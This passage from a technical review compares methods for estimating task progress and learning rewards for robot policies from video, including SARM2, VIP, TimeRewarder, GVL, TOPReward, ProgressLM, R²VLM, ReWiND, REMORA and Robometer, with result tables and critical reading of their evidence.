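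That network's target is the elapsed fraction minus one. When the shirt is flat, the target is −0.40 in the quick recording and −0.20 in the slow one, so the mismatch that SARM's labels removed returns. SARM2 relies on the network to average out the difference, with the primitive as a clue.

The progress network ends in a *mixture of experts*, ten small networks of which only two contribute to each estimate. A component called a gate chooses the two. SARM2 has eight gates, one for each group of similar primitives, and the predicted primitive determines which gate is active. Folding a shirt can therefore use different experts than inserting a plate into a rack.

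Chen and colleagues tested this design on demonstrations of ten tasks, from clearing plates to putting away an umbrella. For two of the tasks, folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard, they also used the earlier rule to sort 36 rollouts per task. They then compared the full model with simpler versions.

| Version | Squared error on demonstrations | Shorts rollouts sorted correctly (of 36) | Whiteboard rollouts sorted correctly (of 36) |
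|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND, with no experts or primitives | 0.036 | 21 | 22 |
| Experts, no primitives | 0.034 | 28 | 28 |
| Experts and primitives, one gate | 0.026 | 29 | 24 |
| Full SARM2, with eight gates | 0.020 | 33 | 30 |

The researchers conclude that the primitives and the separate gates each help. The demonstration errors support this, but the rollout results are less clear. Adding primitives without separate gates gained one correct verdict on shorts and lost four on the whiteboard. Adding experts with no information about primitives gained seven on shorts and six on the whiteboard. Differences of a few rollouts out of 36 could easily be chance, so the table is weak evidence that knowing the primitive is useful by itself.

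The location of the experts mattered more. When the researchers moved them from the output layers into the transformer and kept the primitives and gates, the model correctly sorted only 22 shorts rollouts and 23 whiteboard rollouts, which is worse than the version with no primitives.

Training on more varied tasks also had mixed effects. A version trained on only the five more conventional tasks had a squared error of 0.010 on demonstrations of those tasks, compared with 0.006 for the full model. But it sorted 34 of the shorts rollouts correctly, one more than the full model.

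The primitive classifier is about 85% accurate overall, with 98% for folding T-shirts, 71% for setting a dinner table and 58% for putting away an umbrella. Its accuracy is above 96% for both tasks with rollout tests, so those tests don't show how well SARM2 scores a robot's own attempts when the predicted primitive is often wrong. The list of primitives comes from two-armed robots working at a table. Chen and colleagues expect other kinds of robots, such as mobile ones, to need a new list and a retrained classifier.

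### What stages cost

Marking stages is faster than scoring progress directly. Cao and colleagues timed 12 annotators on 100 recordings. Marking stage boundaries took 1.1 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes for assigning progress scores by hand. Reviewers accepted 96% of the stage labels without changes, but only 76% of the progress scores.

SARM's two T-shirt datasets contain 700 annotated recordings. If each lasts two minutes, marking the stages would take about 26 hours at that speed. The annotators in Mao and colleagues' study were slower. They marked the eight stages of towel folding in 100 samples per eight-hour shift, so 700 would take 56 hours. Both figures are small compared with the 200 hours of demonstrations that SARM can then score automatically, but they cover only one task. A VLM can mark about 3,000 samples in eight hours, but Mao and colleagues found that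 its boundaries, like the human ones, produced stepped progress curves that were poorly aligned with events.

Cao and colleagues need fewer annotated recordings because they describe stages in ordinary language. Their model first learns from 200 mostly short tasks, and a user then gives it a list of stages for a longer one. After further training on 15 annotated recordings per task, the model was more accurate on two assembly tasks than competing models trained on 100.

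SARM's stage labels also assume that every recording goes through the same stages in the same order. If an operator skips a stage because the shirt lands flat, the researchers would discard the recording even though it is a good demonstration. The model by Cao and colleagues accepts a different list or order of stages for each query, but still assumes that finished stages stay finished. If a robot building a model airplane has completed six of nine stages and drops the screw for the seventh, the score correctly returns to 6/9. If it also knocks off an attached wing, the score stays at 6/9 or above as long as the model selects the screw stage.

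The credit for a stage doesn't depend on its difficulty. Cao and colleagues give every stage an equal share, so placing a wing and inserting a screw each count for 1/9 of the airplane assembly. If the user splits the screw insertion into two stages, it counts for 2/10.

SARM gives more credit to stages that take people longer, which may not be the stages that are hard for robots. Folding is worth 0.55 and flattening 0.25. Chen and colleagues trained one policy only on demonstrations shorter than two minutes. It folded 7 of 12 shirts that started flat but none that started crumpled, so flattening was its main obstacle. A reward based on SARM's labels would still give it more than twice as much for folding as for flattening.

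## Reading progress from video without progress labels

Marking stages takes about a minute of work per minute of video, so it is practical only for recordings someone has chosen to annotate. Ordinary video has no stage marks, but the order of its frames shows roughly which moments are closer to the end. One way to use this is to train a network on the order and timing of the frames. Another is to give the frames to a general-purpose VLM, which has already learned about everyday tasks from other data, and ask it how far along the task is.

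### Distance to a picture of the goal

In *VIP*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained a network that converts an image o into a list of numbers, φ(o). Given a picture g of the finished task, the distance between the two lists, d(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖, should shrink as the task advances. The value of the current state is −d(o), and a step that takes the robot from image o to image o′ earns the reward

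R = d(o) − d(o′).

This is a progress difference with −d(o) as the score. For example, if the distance to a picture of a closed drawer falls from 4.0 to 3.7, the robot receives a reward of 0.3.

To train the network, Ma and colleagues treated the people in ordinary videos as reinforcement learning agents that receive a reward of −1 at every frame until they reach the goal, so value again reflects the number of steps remaining, with distant steps discounted. Searching for the policy that earns the most reward while staying close to what the people did would require knowing their actions, but videos don't record the forces and joint movements those people used.

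The same problem has an equivalent "dual" form, provided that an action always has the same result in the same state. The unknown is then the value function instead of the policy, and the formula contains only rewards and the values of consecutive frames. Any video supplies such frames, so the network needs no action labels, and it needs no progress labels either. Each training example is a clip cut at random from a longer video, with its first frame as the start and its last frame as the goal.

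With −d in place of the value, training minimizes

(1 − γ) d(o₁) + log E[exp(1 + γ d(o′) − d(o))],

where o₁ is the first frame of a clip, E is the average over pairs of consecutive frames o and o′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. (The paper prints the second term with the signs of the two distances swapped. That doesn't follow from its own derivation, and it would push the frames the wrong way.)

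The first term pulls the start of the clip toward the goal. The second is large whenever a frame isn't clearly farther from the goal than the frame after it, so it pushes earlier frames away. The intended result is d(o) = 1 + γ d(o′). If γ is 0.9, the distances one, two and three frames before the goal are 1, 1.9 and 2.71.

Training pulls together the two frames that are farthest apart in time. Without this pull, the network could lower the loss forever by stretching every distance. Time-contrastive learning, an older technique, instead pulls neighboring frames together and pushes distant ones apart. Ma and colleagues also found that their distances fell more smoothly over successful videos than those of earlier networks, with fewer rises, which matters because a robot that follows the reward can get stuck just before a rise.

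VIP's network learned from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. Its training data included no robots, but its rewards still worked on them. In a simulated kitchen, a planner that searched for the action sequence with the highest reward solved about 30% of the easier tasks, and 44% with more search. More search often made the results worse when the rewards came from other networks. On a real robot, a policy that learned from about 20 towel-folding demonstrations, weighted by VIP's reward, folded the towel in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 for plain imitation.

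These were strong results in 2022, but VIP needs a picture of the finished task and compares only one image at a time with it, so it can't give sensible scores for a task like the red blocks, where the finished scene looks like the starting scene.

### Predicting the time between two frames

In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that VIP's loss has no lower bound, which makes training unreliable. In a short clip, stretching all the distances can lower the loss's second term by more than it raises the first.

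TimeRewarder replaces the goal picture with a second frame from the same video. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the network predicts

(v − u)/(T − 1).

A video of 101 frames yields 10,100 ordered pairs of frames. The pair (21, 41) has the label 0.20, and (41, 21) has −0.20. The reversed pairs train the network to predict negative progress, even though every video shows a success.

A step-by-step reward depends on neighboring frames, which differ in progress by only 0.01 in this video. Liu and colleagues therefore sample pairs of frames with probability inversely proportional to the gap between them. About 19% of the training pairs are then neighbors, and 0.4% are 50 frames apart. The network predicts a probability for each of 20 bins between −1 and 1. Cao and colleagues do much the same for progress scores.

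During reinforcement learning, the reward for a step is the predicted time from the previous frame to the current one. A step that resembles the demonstrations receives about 0.01, standing still should receive about 0, and undoing work should receive a negative reward. Liu and colleagues add a bonus when the simulator reports success.

TimeRewarder was tested on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 100 successful videos per task and no record of the actions in them. Policies trained with it reached nearly perfect success on nine of the tasks within 200,000 practice steps. On nine tasks, they learned faster and ended with a higher success rate than policies trained with any of the other learned rewards tested.

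It also beat Meta-World's handwritten dense reward on nine tasks, even though that reward uses exact positions from the simulator. Liu and colleagues think the handwritten formulas give too little feedback before the robot touches the object.

On successful videos it hadn't trained on, TimeRewarder's scores matched the order of the frames with an average rank agreement of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. VIP, retrained on the same videos, averaged 0.82.

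Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without reversed pairs, success fell sharply on two tasks in which the robot often fails to grasp the object, because the network scored failed grasps as partial progress. Sampling all pairs with equal probability hurt performance on tasks that need precise contact. Predicting a single number instead of bins hurt performance on tasks with a long setup and a short decisive action, such as lifting a ball after positioning the gripper.

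The labels are still a form of elapsed time, and dividing by each video's length brings back the timing noise that affects elapsed fraction. The Meta-World videos probably have less of this noise, because scripts produced them without the fumbles and pauses that people introduce.

Repeated positions are also a problem, as they are for any estimator that uses only single frames. Liu and colleagues suggest using several recent frames instead.

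Unlike VIP, TimeRewarder needs new training for each task. Videos of people can replace some of the robot videos. For three tasks, Liu and colleagues combined one simulated demonstration with 20 videos of people doing a real-world copy of the task. Neither source was enough by itself, but together they raised success substantially.

### Shuffled frames and written percentages

A VLM might be able to estimate progress on a new task without any example videos of it. The simplest method is to show it a video and ask for a completion percentage at each frame, but in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found that this fails. When the frames are in order, models tend to give steadily rising percentages regardless of what the robot does. They suspect that models learned to rely on chronological order from training on ordinary video.

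Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the video's frames. The model first gets the task description and the opening frame, labeled 0% progress. It then gets 30 frames from the video in random order and writes a whole-number percentage for each. A program puts the percentages back in the order of the video. Because the frames are shuffled, the model can't get the right values by counting upward and has to judge each frame by its content.

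The opening frame has to stay in place because many videos make sense in reverse. Frames of a drawer opening, for example, could also show it closing. The prompt, reproduced in *ROVER* (2025), also includes a warning that the robot may not be skilled and an instruction to give a negative percentage if a frame is further from the goal than the opening scene.

The model writes all its percentages in one response, so each can take the earlier ones into account. A user can also add solved examples to the prompt, each a shuffled video with its correct percentages. These can come from another task, or show a person instead of a robot.

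Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and got mostly positive agreement with frame order on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets. In *OpenGVL*, Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer models, including some with downloadable weights. They used 50 episodes from each of four datasets, with 15 frames per episode and either no examples or two. The table gives the best two-example result in each group.

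| Dataset | Best open model | Best proprietary model | Open as a share of proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Door | 0.82 | 0.97 | 85% |
| Berkeley MVP | 0.47 | 0.68 | 70% |
| CMU Stretch | 0.18 | 0.44 | 41% |
| NYU Franka | 0.14 | 0.41 | 34% |

Budzianowski and colleagues say that open models reach 60% to 70% of the proprietary models' scores. That is about right on average, but the share varies widely, and the open models score close to random on the two harder datasets. Scores also depend on model size. The smallest Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, scored about 0 on all four datasets, while the 32-billion version reached 0.61 on the door dataset.

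Budzianowski and colleagues also tested models on videos of electronic assembly that requires submillimeter precision. They keep these videos private so that no model can train on them. The models did no better than chance without examples, and many scores were still only 0.1 to 0.3 when the models were given two.

GVL can also help find bad training data. In one public dataset of 150 episodes, a Qwen model's scores made one faulty episode stand out. In another dataset, low agreement revealed that the instruction, to dig grass and dump it in a truck, didn't specify how much to dig. But a low score can also mean that the model can't interpret a good video, and GVL alone can't distinguish the two.

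### The probability of "True"

Newer methods use a different output from the same kind of model. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) argue that open models understand the videos better than their written percentages suggest. GVL requires a model to follow a long instruction, write one number for every frame in the right format and use numbers consistently, and a model that does all of this poorly can still recognize a folded towel.

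TOPReward never asks for a number. It gives the model the video up to time t, in the normal order, followed by a statement that the robot in the video completes the task. The prompt asks whether the statement is true. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and TOPReward reads the probability of "True" without letting the model write anything. The score is the logarithm of that probability:

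rₜ = log p("True" | video up to t, task).

Suppose the probability is 1% after two seconds of a video, 10% after five and 50% at the end. The scores are −4.6, −2.3 and −0.7. To draw a progress curve, Chen and colleagues rescale each video so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, which gives 0, 0.59 and 1. This rescaling is possible only once the video is over, and it gives even a failed attempt a 1 at its highest-scoring moment. Comparing attempts, or rewarding a robot while it works, therefore requires the original scores.

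Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings. Below, "order" measures how closely the ranking of a method's progress estimates matches the order of the frames, and "error" is the average difference between the estimates and the progress labels on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | GVL order | GVL error | TOPReward order | TOPReward error |
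|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B (open) | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (proprietary) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

If true progress is spread evenly from 0 to 1, answering 0.5 for every frame gives an error of 0.25. Of the six combinations, only Qwen with TOPReward and Gemini with GVL are useful by that standard. Molmo with GVL has an error of 0.50 and no agreement on order, as we would expect from a model that wrote 0% for every frame.

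On a second set of 497 successful episodes, Qwen's agreement rose from 0.32 with GVL to 0.94 with TOPReward. Robometer, which was trained on robot data, reached 0.86. An open model with no robot-specific training can therefore order the frames of successful videos at least as well as a specialized one.

TOPReward also shows the model the frames in order and queries it separately for each point on the curve, instead of once for all of them, so the comparison doesn't prove that writing numbers was the main problem. Showing the frames in order could also bring back the shortcut that GVL was designed to block. If a model rates longer videos as more complete, its score will rise throughout every successful video.

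To check that the score depends on the task, Chen and colleagues paired 150 successful videos with instructions for other tasks. The average score fell from −1.68 to −5.04, equivalent to a drop in the probability of "True" from about 19% to 0.6%, so the model does take the instruction into account. But the test compares how high the score is, not how fast it rises during a video, so some of the rise could still come from the video's length.

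A judge that was always right and certain would put the probability of "True" near 0 until the task was finished, which would give no information about progress along the way. TOPReward apparently works because models are uncertain, and become less so as the scene starts to look finished. A better judge could therefore give a worse progress curve. The evidence on this is mixed. The larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, separated successful attempts from failures better than the smaller one did, but it ordered frames in the 497 episodes less accurately (0.86 compared with 0.94). On Open X-Embodiment, it ordered frames slightly more accurately (0.89 compared with 0.87).

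TOPReward also depends on the prompt's format. When Chen and colleagues put the same question in the format chatbots use for conversations, Qwen's average agreement on three robot datasets fell from 0.95 to 0.50. Google's interface requires that format, which may explain why Gemini did worse with TOPReward than with GVL.

An estimator's ability to order frames from successful videos doesn't guarantee that it will provide a good reward. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used several estimators to train a simulated robot policy that already succeeded 55.6% of the time. Success fell to 51.1% with TOPReward, but rose to 57.4% with Robometer and 58.9% with their own estimator. A reward based on the simulator's internal state gave 60.7%. Each result comes from a single training run, and repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by one to three percentage points, so the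 smaller differences may be chance. Wu and colleagues rewarded the policy for the level of the score rather than the change in it, which may suit some estimators better than others.

Their own estimator is a Qwen3-VL model further trained on frames from 24 datasets, with elapsed time in tenths as the label. This training lowered its average error from 0.38 to 0.30, which is still higher than the 0.27 that always answering 0.5 would give on evenly spaced frames. An estimator with inaccurate absolute scores can thus still provide a useful reward if it gives higher scores to the states that matter.

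### Models that reason before they score

A VLM can also learn to estimate progress accurately as a percentage. This again requires progress labels, but a program can compute them from existing descriptions of the steps in a recording.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues built ProgressLM to estimate progress from a single image and a demonstration. The model first finds the demonstration step that looks most like the image and explains its choice. It then reasons about whether the image comes before, at or after that step, and outputs a percentage. Suppose a demonstration of clearing a table has a step at 40% with the cup in the gripper, and the image shows the cup just above the tray. The model might choose the 40% step, reason that the cup has moved further, and output 48%.

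Asking existing models to reason this way helped some and hurt others. GPT-5's error fell from 19.9 to 18.9 percentage points, while the error of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model rose from 35.0 to 44.2. Zhang, Qian and colleagues suggest that small models can copy the format of the reasoning without understanding progress any better.

Training was more effective. ProgressLM started as a Qwen2.5-VL model with 3 billion parameters and an error of 35.0. Training on 25,000 examples of written reasoning lowered its error to 21.1. Reinforcement learning on another 20,000 examples then lowered it to 15.3, below GPT-5's, on tasks that weren't in the training data. The model earned rewards for the correct format, the right step and an accurate percentage, with the step counting twice as much as the percentage.

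The results also help explain why written percentages often fail. Many untrained models gave nearly every image one of a few scores, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, while the trained ProgressLM's scores varied smoothly over the whole range. This supports the claim in *TOPReward* that untrained models are bad at expressing progress as a number, but also shows that training can fix the problem.

ProgressLM handles a change of camera angle fairly well. Its error rises from 10.3 when the image and the demonstration share a viewpoint to 15.2 when they don't. The error is 21.2 when the demonstration is a list of written steps instead of pictures. Written steps are harder because the model has to infer what the scene looks like after each one. For example, a task can include lifting the lid off a pot both before and after taking out a pumpkin, and the two steps have nearly the same wording. ProgressLM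 also wrongly classifies 7.9% of answerable images as impossible to score, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.

A single image can't always show how far a task has progressed, as the earlier examples of repeated actions showed. R²VLM, the recurrent-reasoning model by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, relies on a written list of finished and remaining steps. It drafts the list from general knowledge before the video starts. For each clip of two to four seconds, it receives four frames and its previous notes, then updates the notes and writes a new progress percentage. If the agent does things in an unexpected order, the model can merge, split or rearrange the steps.

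Each update takes about the same time however long the task lasts, because the model never rereads the whole video. A version that receives the full video takes longer per update, almost in proportion to the video's length, and its accuracy falls further behind the model's on longer videos.

To keep the model from scoring videos without using the task description, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues added misleading descriptions to the training data that fit the early steps of a video but not the later ones. For example, a video might show someone washing a cup and putting it on a shelf in five steps, with the description "wash the cup and put it in the sink." If the first three steps fit the description, the correct score rises to 60% and stays there for the rest of the video.

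The model first learned from examples of written notes and then through reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the percentage fell within the correct step, how close it was, whether the model correctly recognized the end of the task, and whether its error was smaller than on the previous clip. The last term encouraged the model to correct mistakes in its notes, which it would otherwise carry into every later estimate. Without that term, the average error on simulated household tasks rose from 2.2 to 2.4 points.

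| Model | Error, simulated tasks | Error in change per clip, simulated tasks | Error, real video | Error in change per clip, real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R²VLM | 2.2 | 2.2 | 19.3 | 3.9 |
| GVL with fine-tuning | 6.2 | 8.4 | 26.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.3 | 17.4 | 28.2 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 | 18.4 | 15.5 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

All errors are in percentage points. The simulated tasks come from ALFRED, a set of household chores with fixed sequences of steps, and the real video comes from Ego4D. R²VLM trained on other recordings from the same two collections, an advantage that GPT-5 and Gemini didn't have.

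On real video, R²VLM's lead in overall accuracy is modest. An error of 19.3 isn't much better than the roughly 25 from always answering 50%. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to cluttered scenes and to people doing the same task in different ways.

R²VLM's lead is much larger in measuring changes in progress, which are what a progress reward uses. The training videos from Ego4D contain about nine clips each, so progress rises by about 11 points per clip on average. A model that always reported no change would be off by about 11 points. GPT-5 and Gemini had larger errors than that, while R²VLM's error was 3.9 points.

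Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used these changes as rewards to train a policy in a simulated household. After 50,000 steps of practice, the share of tasks it completed rose from 42% to 50%. With a reward only for finished steps, it stayed at 42%, and with rewards from an untrained Qwen2.5-VL model, it fell to 37%.

ProgressLM and R²VLM both took their progress labels from successful recordings, in which the correct score never falls. The misleading descriptions teach R²VLM that progress can stop, but none of its labels show a finished step being undone.

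## Training on failures, reversals and setbacks

Progress rises with time in successful videos, so if the videos are about equally long, a network can fit their time labels by counting frames. Its score will then keep rising even when a robot drops a cup.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this problem. Its estimator, like SARM, normally receives a position marker for the first frame only. Marking every frame raised the rank agreement between its scores and the frame order of successful videos of new tasks from 0.79 to 0.85. But it lowered agreement from 0.82 to 0.71 when the estimator ranked a policy's failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. Testing on successful videos alone would therefore have favored the version that was worse at judging policies. The researchers suspect that this version had learned to predict rising progress whatever the video showed.

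Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained only on successes can also err in the other direction and undervalue a policy's successful attempts.

### Playing a success backward

ReWiND creates setbacks from successful videos. A program picks a random frame i in a video of T frames, keeps everything up to that frame, and then adds k earlier frames in reverse order:

o₁, …, oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁, …, oᵢ₋ₖ.

The label rises to i/T and then falls. At t frames after the turn, it is (i − t)/T.

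For example, if T is 100, i is 60 and k is 20, the labels rise from 0.01 to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. The program leaves out frames 61 to 100. If the robot has just grasped a cup at frame 60, the reversed part looks roughly like a robot losing its grip.

Each frame keeps its label from the original video, so frame 40 is labeled 0.40 whether the video plays forward or backward. But the label no longer matches the frame's position in the new clip. Frame 40 is now the 80th and last frame, so a network that counted frames would predict 0.80 instead of 0.40, a squared error of 0.16.

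The researchers also pair videos with instructions for other tasks and set every label to 0. For example, a video of a robot opening a drawer is labeled 0 throughout if the instruction is "close the door." This teaches the network to use the instruction. A language model writes 5 to 10 extra wordings of each instruction, so the score depends less on the exact phrasing.

To test the rewards, Zhang and colleagues first trained a policy on demonstrations scored by ReWiND, then let it practice on other tasks. Its reward at each step was the progress score, plus a bonus for success. On eight new Meta-World tasks, the policy reached a success rate of 79% after 100,000 steps, about twice its rate with VLC, the next best estimator. A policy that received only the success bonus stayed near zero. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%, while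 VLC's rewards raised it only from 8% to 10%. A person had to reset the scene and signal each success.

These results are for the whole method, and rewinding is only one part of it. Removing rewinding lowered the ranking agreement on policy attempts from 0.82 to 0.56, although agreement with frame order on the training demonstrations stayed at 1.00. Removing the extra wordings lowered the ranking agreement almost as much, to 0.62.

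Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on SARM. Their version of rewinding puts up to four reversed frames at the end of each training sequence. The table includes the shirt-folding comparison mentioned at the start and another on unloading dishes.

| Task and version | Squared error on demonstrations | Successes recognized (of 12) | Partial successes recognized (of 12) | Failures recognized (of 12) | Classification score |
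|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts, with rewinding | 0.009 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 0.94 |
| Shirts, without | 0.008 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Dishes, with rewinding | 0.013 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 0.67 |
| Dishes, without | 0.013 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 0.50 |

On both tasks, the error on demonstrations does not reveal the problem. On shirts, rewinding corrected five verdicts, all on unsuccessful rollouts. On dishes, it also corrected five verdicts on unsuccessful rollouts but introduced two errors on successful ones, so it may have made the model slightly too pessimistic. The samples are small, but the results agree with those for ReWiND.

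Rewinding teaches a network to recognize lost progress but not stalls. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that an estimator must also distinguish slow but useful work from work that achieves nothing. *WARP-RM* (2026) addresses this by varying the playback speed of successful demonstrations within a clip. The model learns to estimate how much demonstration time has passed since the clip's first frame, and a program converts this into a speed. A speed of 1 is the average pace of the demonstrations, 0 is a stall, and a negative value means the robot is undoing its work.

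### What reversed video leaves out

Reversed video can show impossible events, such as wine flowing up from a mug into a bottle, or a folded shirt opening neatly along its creases instead of bunching up. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to *ReWiND*, but argue that a real robot will never produce such sequences, so the scores for them can't affect the policy.

Training on rewound videos could still do harm. A network might learn to lower its score whenever the gripper retraces its path. It would then miss many real drops, in which the cup falls while the gripper stays where it is, and it would penalize a robot for backing away to get a better grip. But rewinding helped both ReWiND and SARM judge attempts by policies, which contain real mistakes, so it must teach something useful about setbacks, even if it also teaches some false cues.

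The more serious limitation is that every frame of a reversed clip comes from a successful video. *Event2Reward* points out that reversal can't introduce failure states missing from the demonstrations. For example, if no demonstrator let a shirt slide off the table, no reversed clip will show that happening.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) also objects that rewinding ignores what happens in the demonstration. If the random cut falls while the robot is waiting, for example, the label drops even though the robot has lost no progress. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which describes a model that provides a robot's only reward during practice, concludes that the training data must include real non-expert behavior at many levels of completion. Otherwise, the model is likely to overestimate progress in states that experts rarely reach.

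### Labels for real mistakes

Wang and colleagues trained an estimator on real mistakes. Their dataset, ReSTEP, marks the mistakes in episodes of two tasks: turning and pushing parcels, and scanning and storing medicine bottles. Mistakes were much more common when a policy was acting. On the bottle task, 66 of the 959 episodes controlled entirely by people contain a mistake, compared with 179 of the 244 in which a policy acted and a person stepped in when necessary.

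The parcel episodes contain only 18 marked mistakes, and the bottle episodes contain 400. Outside the mistakes, the label rises in a straight line within each stage, as in SARM. During a mistake it falls by β per frame, where

β = min(α, v/L).

Here α is the rate at which the label was rising before the mistake, v is the label's value when the mistake starts, and L is the length of the mistake in frames. The label therefore never falls faster than it was rising and never drops below 0. After the mistake, it rises at a new rate that brings it to the stage's normal end value on time.

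For example, suppose a stage lasts 200 frames and its label should rise from 0.20 to 0.60, or by 0.002 per frame. At frame 100, when the label is 0.40, the robot starts to lose its grip on a bottle, and the mistake lasts 40 frames. Since v/L is 0.01, β is 0.002, and the label falls to 0.32. The label then has to rise by 0.28 in the remaining 60 frames to reach 0.60, or about 0.0047 per frame, which is more than twice as fast as before.

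The direction of these labels is more reliable than their size. If the same mistake had lasted only 10 frames, the label would have dropped by 0.02 instead of 0.08, even if the bottle had ended up in the same place. Wang and colleagues describe the labels as a proxy for setbacks and recovery.

The REMORA estimator predicts a probability for each of 201 progress values. When the robot's view fits two stages, REMORA finds the peaks in this distribution and picks the one closest to its previous estimate, instead of averaging them. For example, with peaks at 0.25 and 0.75 and a previous estimate of 0.73, it picks 0.75. If a real setback moves the probability to a new peak at 0.60, the estimate can fall to that value. The model also keeps a small memory of earlier images for each camera and updates it at every frame.

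Wang and colleagues compared REMORA with a version of SARM trained on the same labels. They also tested REMORA with the median of the distribution instead of the nearest peak. The errors below are on a 100-point scale, and "order" is the rank agreement with the labels.

| Model | Error, parcels | Order, parcels | Error, bottles | Order, bottles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 1.1 | 0.999 | 3.3 | 0.959 |
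| REMORA with the median | 1.1 | 0.999 | 6.0 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 1.8 | 0.988 | 3.5 | 0.978 |

REMORA's clearest advantage is on parcels, where only one of the 196 test episodes contains a mistake. On bottles, where 25 of 120 episodes contain mistakes, its error is only slightly lower than SARM's, and SARM orders the frames better. REMORA's scores are much smoother on both tasks, which matters for a reward based on small differences between scores. Without picking the nearest peak, REMORA's error on bottles nearly doubled.

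The experiment doesn't show how much the real mistakes helped, because both models and all the tested variants learned from them. Wang and colleagues leave training a policy with these scores to future work.

### Judging which attempt is better

Marking mistakes frame by frame is slow, and many failures have no obvious progress value. It is usually easier to tell which of two attempts went better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, use such comparisons to learn from failed attempts that have no progress labels. Their model, Robometer, is a VLM with 4 billion parameters and three additional outputs. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

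- The *preference loss* covers pairs of videos. The model receives an instruction and two videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. It is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1.
- The *progress loss* covers individual frames of videos with known progress. For successful demonstrations, the target is the elapsed fraction, spread over ten bins.
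- The *success loss* trains the model to predict whether the task is finished at each frame. In a successful demonstration, the target is 0 until the last frame and 1 there.

There are three kinds of pairs. The first contrasts a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different known scores. The second contrasts a video that matches the instruction with a video of another task, which has a progress target of 0 throughout. The third contrasts a successful clip with a rewound version of itself, which has falling progress targets. The model receives eight frames from each video, so it can't use an attempt's length to judge its quality.

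The training set, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 recordings and covers 21 types of robot. About 140,000 of them, or 13%, come from collections that include failed or weaker attempts, and almost three quarters of those are simulated. In one set of 108,118 recordings, operators stopped the camera at varied times after finishing the task, so the fraction of time elapsed would be a poor label for progress. Liang and colleagues used this set only for the preference loss, which relies on comparisons.

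The model was tested on new recordings from three institutions. The ranking score in the table, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs of attempts ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. The last column shows the average gap between the final scores of successful and failed attempts.

| Training | Order of frames in successes | Ranking of attempts | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
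| Progress labels, no comparisons | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The score for ordering frames in successful videos again barely changes, while the ranking score doubles. About two thirds of that improvement comes before the model is trained on any recordings of failed attempts, when its comparisons have to come mainly from rewound videos and mismatched instructions.

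Failed recordings helped more in a simulated test, where they raised the ranking score from 0.74 to 0.92. But the researchers made both the training and test failures by replaying demonstrations with random noise in the actions, so the model was tested on the same kind of failure it had been trained on.

The starting model mattered even more than the training method. Liang and colleagues used the same losses and data to train an enlarged version of ReWiND's network, which isn't a VLM, and its ranking score on the new recordings was 0.01.

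One weakness of using comparisons between whole attempts to learn step-by-step rewards is that, as *Event2Reward* observes, a judgment on the whole attempt doesn't determine when progress was gained or lost. For example, a robot may make good progress for 40 frames before it drops an object and fails, or it may drop the object and still succeed. In Robometer, the preference and the progress score also come from separate outputs, so a failure with no progress label affects the progress score only through the parts of the network that both outputs share.

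*Event2Reward* instead compares moments within one attempt. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.60 just before a robot drops a cup and 0.62 once it has picked the cup up again. While the cup is on the table, the score should be below both values by some margin m. For a score p, the penalty is

max(0, p − 0.60 + m)².

With a margin of 0.10, a score of 0.58 has a penalty of 0.0064, and a score of 0.50 or less has none. Annotators only have to mark the event and the moments to compare. Marking five imperfect attempts at a new task took about a minute.

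To compare the two approaches, the researchers trained policies on four simulated tasks, with rewards from different versions of one estimator. The success rate, averaged over the course of training, was 19.6% when the estimator had learned only from time labels, 19.4% when it had also learned from comparisons of whole attempts, and 36.7% when the added comparisons were of moments instead. Keeping the extra data but turning off the penalty lowered the rate to 19.1%, so the improvement came from the penalty.

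The lack of any benefit from comparing whole attempts does not necessarily contradict the Robometer results. Ranking attempts by their final scores is close to what Robometer's preference loss trains, while these policies depended on changes from one step to the next. However, Liang and colleagues found that policies learned faster with comparisons on two other simulated tasks, so it is still uncertain how much whole-attempt comparisons improve rewards.

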